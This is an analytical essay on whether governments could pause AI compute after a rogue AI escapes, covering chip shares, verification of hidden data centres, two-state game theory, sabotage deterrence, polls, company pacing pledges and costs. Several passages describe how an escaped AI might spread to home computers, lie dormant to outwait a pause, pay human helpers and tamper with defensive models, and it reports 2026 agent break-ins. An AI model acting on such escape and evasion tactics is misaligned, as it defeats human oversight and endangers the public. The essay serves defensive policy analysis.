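An AI that controlled 1 per cent of the world's capable home computers would have 67,500 H100-equivalents. Another 1 per cent of data-centre compute would add 400,000. A pause that cut data-centre compute by 99 per cent would reduce that second source to 4,000 and shrink the AI's total by about 85 per cent. This is the best argument for pausing even after an AI has escaped, because it would have far fewer copies at work and they would run more slowly.

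The cut would also make it harder for the AI to improve itself. Even if its home computers had links as fast as a data centre's, repeating Grok 4's training run on them would take four to ten months. With ordinary home connections, it would probably take years.

But the defenders would lose a larger share of their computing power than the AI would. Before the pause, the world's data centres have about 600 times as much compute as the AI has on home computers. Cutting data-centre compute by 90 per cent would reduce that ratio to about 60 to 1, and cutting it by 99 per cent would reduce it to about 6 to 1. If hospitals and other essential services needed most of what remained, the defenders might have little more compute than the AI.

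That comparison overstates the loss, because data centres normally spend little of their compute on hunting rogue AI. If defenders used 1 per cent of it before the pause and were given all that remained after a 99 per cent cut, they would lose nothing. The order should therefore reserve a fixed amount for defence, at sites that inspectors watch closely, and name the organisations that may use it. Hugging Face relied on AI tools to reconstruct a single break-in, and investigators searching millions of computers would need much more help.

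Defenders would also have to be sure that their own AI wasn't helping the escaped one. A model from the same family might share the escaped AI's flaws, or the escaped AI might have tampered with it. Older models are less likely to be compromised but also less capable. Governments could choose and test a few defensive models from different developers beforehand, and keep their weights offline until they were needed.

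An escaped AI might stop spreading, leave copies of itself on drives and idle computers, and wait a year or two for the chips to come back on. Investigators would see fewer signs of it over time, as they would if they were successfully removing it. To guard against this, they could keep searching for its files after the activity stopped, and keep each restarted data centre disconnected from outside networks until someone had checked it.

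A pause would also not stop people from helping the AI. Five hundred gigabytes fits on a pocket-sized drive. An employee whom the AI had persuaded or paid could take a copy home, post it to another country or run it on a single server in a rented warehouse. The AI might also have hired people who did not know whom they were working for. Switching off data centres would cut off its contact with some of them, but those who already had money and instructions could carry on. Police and banks would have to find these helpers by tracing payments, server deliveries and visits to data centres, with most of the AI tools they normally use for such work switched off.

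## States that refuse to join or break the pause

Some states might never join the pause (holdouts), and others might join and then break it, openly or in secret (defectors). Any country that kept its data centres running would leave an escaped AI with far better hardware than home computers. A few such countries could keep enough compute running to prevent a deep cut in the global total. Governments that expect holdouts or defectors may also decide not to halt their own chips.

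### Who has the chips

About 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States, about 10 per cent is in China, including chips that China makes itself, and about 18 per cent is in all other countries combined. These estimates, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, rely largely on customs records. The American share is rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) puts it at 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026. It also reports that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, so the average chip there is only about half as fast as the average elsewhere. Inspectors in China would therefore have to check about twice as many chips for the same computing power.

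The table applies the shares since 2022 to a world total of 40 million H100-equivalents.

| Countries that stop all their AI chips | Size of the cut | H100-equivalents left running |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States only | 72 per cent | 11.2 million |
| United States and China | 82 per cent | 7.2 million |
| Every country except China | 90 per cent | 4 million |
| Every country except the United States | 28 per cent | 28.8 million |

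A 90 per cent cut in global compute is impossible without the United States. It would be barely possible without China, because every other country would have to stop every chip, including those that hospitals rely on. If the United States and China both halted all their compute, other countries would still have to stop a little under half of theirs to reach a 90 per cent cut, and about 94 per cent to reach a 99 per cent cut. Even 94 per cent would be too little if either the United States or China kept any chips running for defence.

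China's position may become stronger. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China will have about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute by 2031, so China alone could block a 90 per cent cut.

American companies own some of the chips in other countries. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An order from the US government to these companies could therefore stop some foreign sites too, unless the host government told local staff to ignore the order or took over the building.

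The supply of new chips depends on even fewer countries. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*). Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). If Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands stopped deliveries, most holdouts would get almost no new chips.

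China could still make some AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia accounts for a little over 60 per cent of the world's total, so if the world's stock grows by about 25 million H100-equivalents this year, Huawei might add up to 600,000. That is a small fraction of the 40 million in the stock, but more than the 400,000 that a 99 per cent cut would leave running. Huawei's main limit for now is memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, although Nvidia will also get more computing out of each unit of memory.

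### A game between two states

Suppose two states hear the same alarm, and each must either halt its AI chips or keep them running. If both halt, each gets 3 points. If one runs alone, it gets 4 for its lead, and the other gets 0. If both run, they get 1 each. Running also risks a catastrophe that would cost both states 10 points, with probability *p* if one state runs and *q* if both do. The numbers are invented, but they reflect both the temptation to cheat and the danger of doing so.

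| | B halts | B runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A halts | Each gets 3 | A gets −10*p*, B gets 4 − 10*p* |
| A runs | A gets 4 − 10*p*, B gets −10*p* | Each gets 1 − 10*q* |

Without any danger, each state would do better by running, whatever the other did, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both would run and get 1, although both would prefer 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

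The risk of catastrophe, *p*, can make a joint halt stable. If its rival halts, a state gets a payoff of 3 by halting too, or 4 − 10*p* by running. Once *p* reaches 10 per cent, running is no better than halting, so neither state has a reason to break the pause.

But it can also be stable for both states to keep running. A state whose rival runs gets 1 − 10*q* by running too, or −10*p* by halting, so it will keep running unless *q* exceeds *p* by more than 10 percentage points. If *p* is 20 per cent and *q* is 25 per cent, two running states each lose 1.5 points on average, while a state that halts alone loses 2. Two governments that both see a one in four chance of catastrophe could therefore keep running because each expects the other to.

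Each state needs some confidence that its rival will halt. If *p* is above 10 per cent and *q* exceeds it by less than 10 points, the rival's chance of halting has to be at least

(1 − 10(*q* − *p*)) / (10(2*p* − *q*)).

| Chance of catastrophe if one runs | If both run | Confidence needed that the other will halt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 per cent | 14 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 15 per cent | 20 per cent | 50 per cent |
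| 20 per cent | 25 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 35 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 45 per cent | None |

Governments that are barely convinced of the danger would want to be nearly certain that the others would pause too. Stronger evidence of the danger would let them pause with weaker assurances.

One sceptical government can make a joint halt fail. If it puts *p* at 5 per cent and *q* at 10 per cent, it will run whatever its rival does, and the rival may then run too, however worried it is. A penalty could persuade the sceptic to halt. If inspectors have a chance *d* of catching a state that runs alone, and the penalty is *c* points, joint halting is stable when 10*p* + *dc* is at least 1. A penalty of 1 point and a 50 per cent chance of detection would be just enough for this sceptic.

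The game is harsher than reality in one way, because real governments can change their minds. A state that halts first and then finds its rival still running its chips can switch its own back on. If it finds out within a month, the rival gains at most a month's lead. Fast detection therefore makes cheating less tempting and halting first less risky.

### Checking that the other side has stopped

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is the most detailed plan for such checks. It is designed for a standing ban that could last decades, but a pause would need many of the same checks. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that governed the agreement. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.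 The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, one five-hundredth the size of Grok 4's, and require approval for those above 10²².

To find existing chips, governments would combine sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity data, whistleblower tips and challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites. The United States and China would also each run their own checks. Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume the other is hiding chips, so neither would be satisfied with voluntary declarations.

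The proposal would also restrict research into better algorithms. Research is harder to check than chips, but the proposal estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Officials could interview them and notice if many stopped publishing or moved to the same remote town.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests further checks. Suppliers' records could reveal an undeclared data centre, because data centres need many specialised parts besides chips. Tamper-evident cameras, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency uses at nuclear sites, could show whether anyone had moved the chips or interfered with other monitoring equipment. Inspectors could also check declared data centres for hidden rooms.

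Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) broadly agree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* that traditional arms control is poorly suited to advanced AI. Two of them, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, point out that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a state's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. This is a serious problem for a treaty that bans some uses and allows others. Until states start asking for exemptions, the problem matters less during a full halt, because inspectors can count sealed racks without learning what the chips computed before.

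Smuggled chips would be an early test of whether owners declare their compute honestly. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's total compute at the time. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites another estimate of more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025. Owners who declared these chips would be admitting to illegal purchases, so the United States might have to offer an amnesty to get an honest count. Epoch AI's estimate excludes compute that Chinese customers rent in other countries, which the host governments could halt themselves.

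A state that has stopped in good faith could still restart quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving AI chips intact might give the world little time to react if a country broke the agreement. Destroying the chips and the chip factories could extend that time to a decade or more, but nobody would do this for a pause of a year or two. Inspectors could instead remove a part that every cluster needs, such as its network switches, and store it behind locks that the two states could only open together. A defector would then need to find replacements, which would probably take weeks and might attract attention. Chip licences would achieve the same thing more simply if they were ready.

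Distrust could also slow the halt. The two states might prefer to stop a tenth of their chips at a time and check each other after every step, so that neither was far ahead. With two days of checking between steps, the last tenth would stop 18 days after the first. That would be acceptable for a pause meant to buy research time, but much too slow if an AI was already spreading. Governments that had exchanged lists of chips and rehearsed inspections beforehand could stop more chips at each step.

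### How large a hidden data centre could be

Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden chips is the part of an AI agreement most likely to fail as the compute needed for dangerous AI falls. Inspectors can watch a known site, but a hidden one becomes harder to find as it gets smaller. The last column below uses the same assumptions about training speed as the earlier estimates for Grok 4.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider might notice | Time to repeat Grok 4's training run |
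| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 megawatts | A very large power supply and cooling plant | 3 to 6 months |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment on a fairly small building | 2 to 5 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | Over 20 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container | Over 200 years |

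Cooling equipment is the best clue to a data centre in satellite images. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. A 10,000-chip data centre needs only about 2,000 square metres, so a row of cooling towers beside it looks unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images and missed every smaller one. This is only one analysis, it included few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better.

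Electricity records are less conclusive. A power company can easily see a constant ten-megawatt load, but paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines use electricity in much the same way. A site could also generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a government might be able to power 100,000 H100s in secret. They also report that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a site needing 130 megawatts today could do the same work with about 50 in two years.

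Sales records give a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could contain no more than those missing chips, which probably have many owners. They conclude that analysts could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody was trying to hide them, but could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 if a state was trying.

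During a pause, a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could not repeat Grok 4's training run within two years at today's efficiency, but a site with 100,000 could repeat it several times in that period.

The sea is a possible but poor place to hide a data centre. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents could work under water. But large training runs need a lot of hands-on repairs, which are extremely difficult there. Satellite monitoring of shipyards and cable-laying vessels would be more likely to detect construction or maintenance than the finished site. A data centre in a disused mine would be much easier to maintain, and the owner could pass off the building work as mining.

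A secret compute site threatens a long pause more than it threatens the first response to an escaped AI. Its owners would probably keep it off the internet to avoid detection, which would also make it hard for an escaped AI to reach. The exception is an AI that started at the secret site, because nobody outside would know there was anything to stop.

### Sanctions, sabotage and force

Scher and colleagues propose that states respond to a violation with diplomacy and economic sanctions first. If those failed, states could use other means to disrupt or slow the project. Member states would also refuse to sell chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement. That would not stop a holdout from using the chips it already has, but refusing to rent it cloud computing would take effect at once.

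Rewards might work better on some states. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. China already has one reason to join a halt, because it would switch off about 4 million H100-equivalents while the United States switched off nearly 29 million. American officials may see this difference as a reason to refuse.

Governments could also threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after Cold War mutual assured destruction. AI projects are vulnerable to cyberattacks and other sabotage, so a state might not try to build a destabilising AI if it expected rivals to sabotage the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist between the major powers, and deny calling for attacks. In the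 two-state game, a credible threat of sabotage would lower the 4 points a state gets for running alone.

Barnett and Scher argue that the threat works only if states set clear limits that others can monitor, and are able and willing to attack anyone who crosses them. Security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival governments to spy on the projects and sabotage them. This compromise is dangerous if the AI is misaligned, because it may be able to escape through the same weaknesses that saboteurs use. Barnett and Scher also ask whether sabotage could be repeated. A second attack might fail if the first led the developer to repair its defences.

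*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also objects that MAIM can deter the people in charge only if they already believe in it. Deterrence would probably also be temporary, since AI hardware and algorithms will keep improving. The article accepts that threats of sabotage could lead to war, but argues that an unrestrained race could too, and that deterrence might at least gain time for safety research.

In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller explains that threats to retaliate are weaker because a state may not know who carried out a cyberattack or an act of sabotage. An AI emergency would make this worse, because a government whose data centres suddenly failed might blame a rival for damage that a rogue AI had done, as players in RAND's exercise suspected China.

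Bombing data centres would be easier to attribute and much more dangerous. In the same collection, James Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to end any country's vulnerability to nuclear retaliation. If he is right, neither the United States nor China could safely use force to make the other halt. They could threaten a smaller holdout, but even a limited war would make it harder for governments to cooperate against the AI.

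### The talks of late 2026

American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI but have not publicly agreed to stop any AI development. According to Axios, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents after a summit in September. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI under human control. Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this.

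In an emergency, one government could use the incident channel to warn the other within minutes. The warning would not oblige the other government to act, and that government would still have to decide whether to believe it. Neither side would have a list of the other's chips or a right to inspect them.

Britain has a wider agreement in mind. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It has four aims:

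- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- the public can trust that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors

The UK AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 next meets, in Miami.

A standby pause would fit the first aim, but the announcement contains nothing about halting compute, counting chips or dealing with a state that refuses. Taiwan, which makes almost all the leading chips, is not a member of the G20. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's coverage, says Burnham will have to reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies on a very tight timetable. A promise to report incidents may be the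 most he can get from all of them. That would still help, because governments need to know about an incident before they can join a halt over it.

### What one state or a small coalition could do

If the United States halted alone, it would cut the world's AI compute by 72 per cent. If each chip could do ten times as much every year, the chips left elsewhere would make up for that in about seven months, even if nobody added to them. If China halted too, it would take about nine months. Scher and colleagues used a different method and got a similar figure for the United States. They estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think a pact between the two countries without global enforcement might hold for a couple of years before the next competitor caught up.

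A unilateral American halt would be most effective if the dangerous AI were American and had not spread abroad. It could then remove most of the danger, unlike in the two-state game, where the rival's chips are just as risky. The agents in the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic came from American developers, and most of the hardware that could run a leading model at full speed is in the United States.

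That advantage disappears quickly once the AI starts to spread. If it placed three copies at random on the world's AI hardware, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one was outside the United States, and with ten copies the chance would be 96 per cent. A government acting alone should therefore also stop large transfers of data abroad as soon as it suspects an escape, even before it decides to halt any chips.

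Holdouts might still agree to a narrower request. Investigators could send every cloud company a digital fingerprint of the stolen weights and ask it to search its storage for matching files. China would not have to switch off its data centres for this search, and it would have good reason to remove a foreign AI that nobody controlled. The method would miss copies that the AI had compressed or altered. A government might be tempted to keep any copy it found, since the weights of a leading American model would be valuable to its own developers.

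A coalition without the United States or China could not cut global compute deeply, but members such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could withhold chips, memory and chipmaking equipment from any country that did not pause. This would keep most holdouts from adding compute during the pause and leave China to rely on what it could make or smuggle.

A country that halted first could try to bring others in by setting a deadline. The United States might stop its chips for thirty days, let Chinese inspectors confirm this at the largest sites, and share its evidence about the AI. If China then joined, the pause would continue. If it refused, American officials would have to choose between restarting with the danger unresolved and staying paused while China caught up. China's leaders would know this, so they might wait to see which the Americans chose.

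## Whether governments and companies would use it

People who support building the means to halt AI might still oppose using it in an emergency. In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Four months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. These positions are consistent, because someone can support building a standby pause without promising to use it.

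### What Americans say they want

In mid-September, the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 48 per cent chose the answer that AI is "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks. Another 31 per cent wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The margin of error was 2.2 points. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) reports that people who voted for Kamala Harris in the 2024 presidential election favoured a pause by 58 per cent to 28, while Donald Trump's voters favoured it by 44 to 40.

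Fewer people choose to stop AI development when they can choose to slow it instead. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, gave Americans four options. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Many of those who chose a pause in the Politico poll might have preferred a slowdown.

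These questions were about developing new AI. A compute pause would also take away services that people already use, so it might be less popular than the polls suggest. But people answered the questions in ordinary times, and a frightening emergency could change many minds within a day.

Fear of AI also doesn't make it a priority for voters. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June, before the summer's break-ins became public. Of those surveyed, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. A politician would have lost few votes by doing nothing about AI.

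*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of 2,140 adults held that view by late September, including 54 per cent of Republicans. That gives politicians in both parties some public support for building a pause mechanism, but they would need much more to switch off a service their voters were using.

### What the companies have offered

Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from employees of the leading AI companies. They warned that automated research could outrun people's ability to understand or control AI, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By mid-September, the statement had 1,293 signatures, according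 to Perez. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

This is strong support for building something, from people who know the technology well, but it isn't an endorsement of a 90 per cent compute cut. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* interprets "pacing" as moderating when developers create AI above a given level of ability, which doesn't have to involve switching off any existing model.

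On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a plan with three steps:

- outside evaluators work inside each leading company with access like an employee's
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones

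Perez says the plan includes coordinated capability checkpoints, at which companies would show that their safeguards had kept up before going further. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan the same day. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that it took nine hours for all four companies to back a slower pace. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

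Amodei agrees with Buterin that an extra year or two would help. He thinks that time, if spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk. In 2023 he saw little point in a slowdown because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones, but he says today's models are excellent for this. A deep compute cut would leave researchers fewer chips for studying them, which is one reason a developer might prefer pacing to a pause.

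OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed his company to admitting evaluators too. Parekh adds that OpenAI has proposed gauging capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Companies could agree not to train past a certain score until evaluators had checked the previous model. The score is available during training, before anyone has tested for dangerous abilities. But reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity, and perplexity doesn't measure the model's aims.

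By the end of November, Anthropic had started to slow some of its own work. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves its safeguards against misuse. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make this wait 60 to 90 days.

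Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Claude might go through six more generations between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Anthropic's wait would then add at most 84 days, and the proposed law would add between 360 and 540. The law could therefore gain about as much time as the shorter of Buterin's pauses, if there were six generations and nobody got around the law.

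A company could hardly pause for two years on its own. Parekh relays Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so the company would lose its whole lead. Even if it had concluded that its model was dangerous, it would have to weigh that danger against the chance that a less careful rival would overtake it.

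Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself, noting that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow. A slowdown could help Anthropic keep its lead. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so many would doubt a company's explanation for stopping or not stopping.

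The companies' staff might push harder for a pause. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Internal tests had shown that these models were hard to contain or control. Some employees thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Employees with these doubts would probably willingly carry out an order to halt.

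### What governments have said

The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). The argument in the headline is that American superintelligences would still steamroll anyone who had such a switch. This is a good argument against relying on a British switch alone, because Britain has only a small share of the world's AI chips and can't order American data centres to stop. It is also an argument for an international switch, which Britain could help design. Britain later called for humans to keep control of AI, but that call didn't include an international switch.

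*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing AI because he fears that China would gain an advantage. But he seems to expect that people could stop a dangerous system, and Axios quotes him as saying that "we'll have a little gear" to do it. Perez points out that Trump's June executive order expressly declines to authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The White House has also published an accord on superintelligence that, according to Amodei, recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators.

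Yet this administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, within about a day of Amazon's warning. It will evidently act against a particular model when officials see a threat to national security. A worldwide compute pause is much harder to reconcile with the president's views, because most of the chips it would stop are American.

Frazier and Klaassen cite a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development without waiting for an emergency. Such a pause wouldn't depend on detecting an escape in time. But its supporters would have to persuade Congress without evidence of a particular escape, and while the White House opposes a slowdown.

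### What a halt would cost

Nobody has reliably estimated the cost of a compute pause, but sales, rents and lost output indicate its scale. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped*, puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July. If sales fell in proportion to compute, cutting compute by 90 per cent for one year would cost them $90 billion in revenue.

Those sales are only part of what the world's AI chips are worth. Renting out 40 million H100-equivalents at $2.50 an hour each, the rate assumed earlier for an escaped AI's servers, would bring in about $880 billion a year. Newer chips do the same work more cheaply, so the true value could be half that. The table also shows the loss if world output, roughly $120 trillion a year, fell by 1 per cent.

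| Measure of the loss | 90 per cent cut for one year | 99 per cent cut for two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales at OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion | $200 billion |
| Rental value of the idle chips | $790 billion | $1.7 trillion |
| A 1 per cent fall in world output | $1.2 trillion | $2.4 trillion |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice. The last row is a pure guess. AI might still be adding less than 1 per cent to output, but a sudden halt could also cause a financial crisis that did far more damage than losing the software itself.

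AI companies would still owe money during the pause. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Some contracts might excuse payment during a government-ordered shutdown, but then the cloud companies and their lenders would bear the loss. Officials deciding whether to halt an AI could therefore also have to decide whether to rescue banks in the same week.

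A pause would affect a very large number of people, but not equally. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September. If each person used as much compute as OpenAI's users needed in 2025, the tenth of the chips left after a 90 per cent cut could serve more than 4 billion people, so ordinary chatbots could in principle keep running. The main losses would fall on businesses whose AI agents work for hours at a time, and on anyone whose provider had no working chips. This assumes that officials could choose what the remaining chips did, which Buterin's all-or-nothing lock is designed to prevent.

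A compensation fund financed by a 1 per cent levy on OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales would raise $1 billion a year, too little to cover losses of hundreds of billions. Governments could instead promise in advance to suspend debt repayments on idle data centres for the length of the pause. Lenders would dislike this, but chip owners would have less reason to fight a pause order in court.

### Why the price of stopping keeps rising

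As people rely more on AI, halting it becomes more disruptive. A company that has just begun using AI agents can give the work back to its staff. Five years later, those staff may have left, and the company may have nobody who remembers how to do the work without the agents. The pause is most likely to be needed once AI is very capable, which is also when people will probably depend on it most.

Suppose officials compare the cost of a pause, *C*, with the harm an uncontrolled AI would do, *H*. If the pause is certain to prevent the harm, it is worth ordering when the chance that the danger is real is at least

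*C* / *H*.

The next table starts with the rental estimate of $1.7 trillion for the cost of the pause and holds the harm constant at $20 trillion. The cost doubles every year, which is slower than the recent growth in both AI compute and Anthropic's revenue.

| Years from now | Cost of the pause | Chance of real danger needed to justify it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $1.7 trillion | 9 per cent |
| 1 | $3.4 trillion | 17 per cent |
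| 2 | $6.8 trillion | 34 per cent |
| 3 | $13.6 trillion | 68 per cent |
| 4 | $27.2 trillion | No evidence would be enough |

An alarm with a 15 per cent chance of being right would justify the pause today, but not a year from now. If the pause had only a 50 per cent chance of working, the probability needed to justify it would double in each case, and the same alarm would not be enough even today.

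The harm would probably grow too, because a more capable AI with access to more of the economy could do more damage. If the harm also doubled every year, the threshold would stay at 9 per cent. But officials would see the cost of a pause in their own budgets while experts were still arguing about the danger. If the pause worked, the catastrophe would not happen, so officials would also lack proof that the pause had been worth it.

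Governments can slow the rise in the cost of a pause by keeping fallbacks that work without AI. A short provisional halt would also remain affordable after a two-year worldwide pause had become too expensive.

### Whether the pause needs an army behind it

The critic who called Buterin's idea naive argued that military enforcement "clearly won't happen", and that without it even a moderate slowdown was unlikely. In his fuller answer, as reported by Coinlive, Buterin said a pause enforced by hardware is easier than other pauses because governments would make the critical decisions before the dangerous period began. A country that then wanted to defect would have to manufacture new chips, which would take months of preparation, instead of just secretly flipping some switches.

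Locks in the chips would help with the growing burden of a pause. A government could agree to them now, when nobody has to give up any computing, and would find it harder to back out later. During the emergency, other governments would not need to send soldiers to data centres full of locked chips, because the chips would stop working when their permission expired.

But the reply assumes that the locks are already in place and that nobody can remove them. Almost none of the world's AI chips have such a lock today, so a defector wouldn't need to manufacture anything. A pause would also require someone to withhold the signature. If the people at all three international bodies kept signing because a halt seemed too expensive, the chips would keep running.

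The critic is therefore mostly right about a pause ordered in 2026. Buterin has a better case for one in the 2030s, if governments start soon and cover the existing chips. Even then, using force against a nuclear power would be too dangerous to rely on, so the pause would last only if the United States and China both preferred keeping it to breaking it.

### What the summer's warnings led to

Some supporters of a pause expect a frightening but survivable incident to create the political will for one. The break-ins of 2026 partly tested this expectation, and they prompted a lot of activity.

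| Response | What it stopped |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic reviewed its records | All of its hacking tests, from 23 July |
| OpenAI contained its agents | Training and use of the main model involved, from 25 July |
| Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure | Nothing so far |
| Employees published their pacing statement | Nothing directly |
| AI company leaders backed a slower pace | Nothing at first, though Anthropic later delayed a training run |
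| California sued OpenAI on 16 November | Nothing so far |

Companies halted some of their own work, but no government appears to have ordered a halt because of these incidents. The June order against Anthropic's models came before the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei says the six-week delay wasn't a response to any specific incident, although he had named that break-in as one of his two main reasons for wanting a slower pace.

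This doesn't prove that governments would ignore something worse. OpenAI suspended the model within days of telling the public, so officials had little left to stop. The damage was small and nobody was hurt. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months of his September essay, a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An incident on that scale would put governments under far more pressure to act, but they would struggle to pause compute if they hadn't built the means to do so beforehand.

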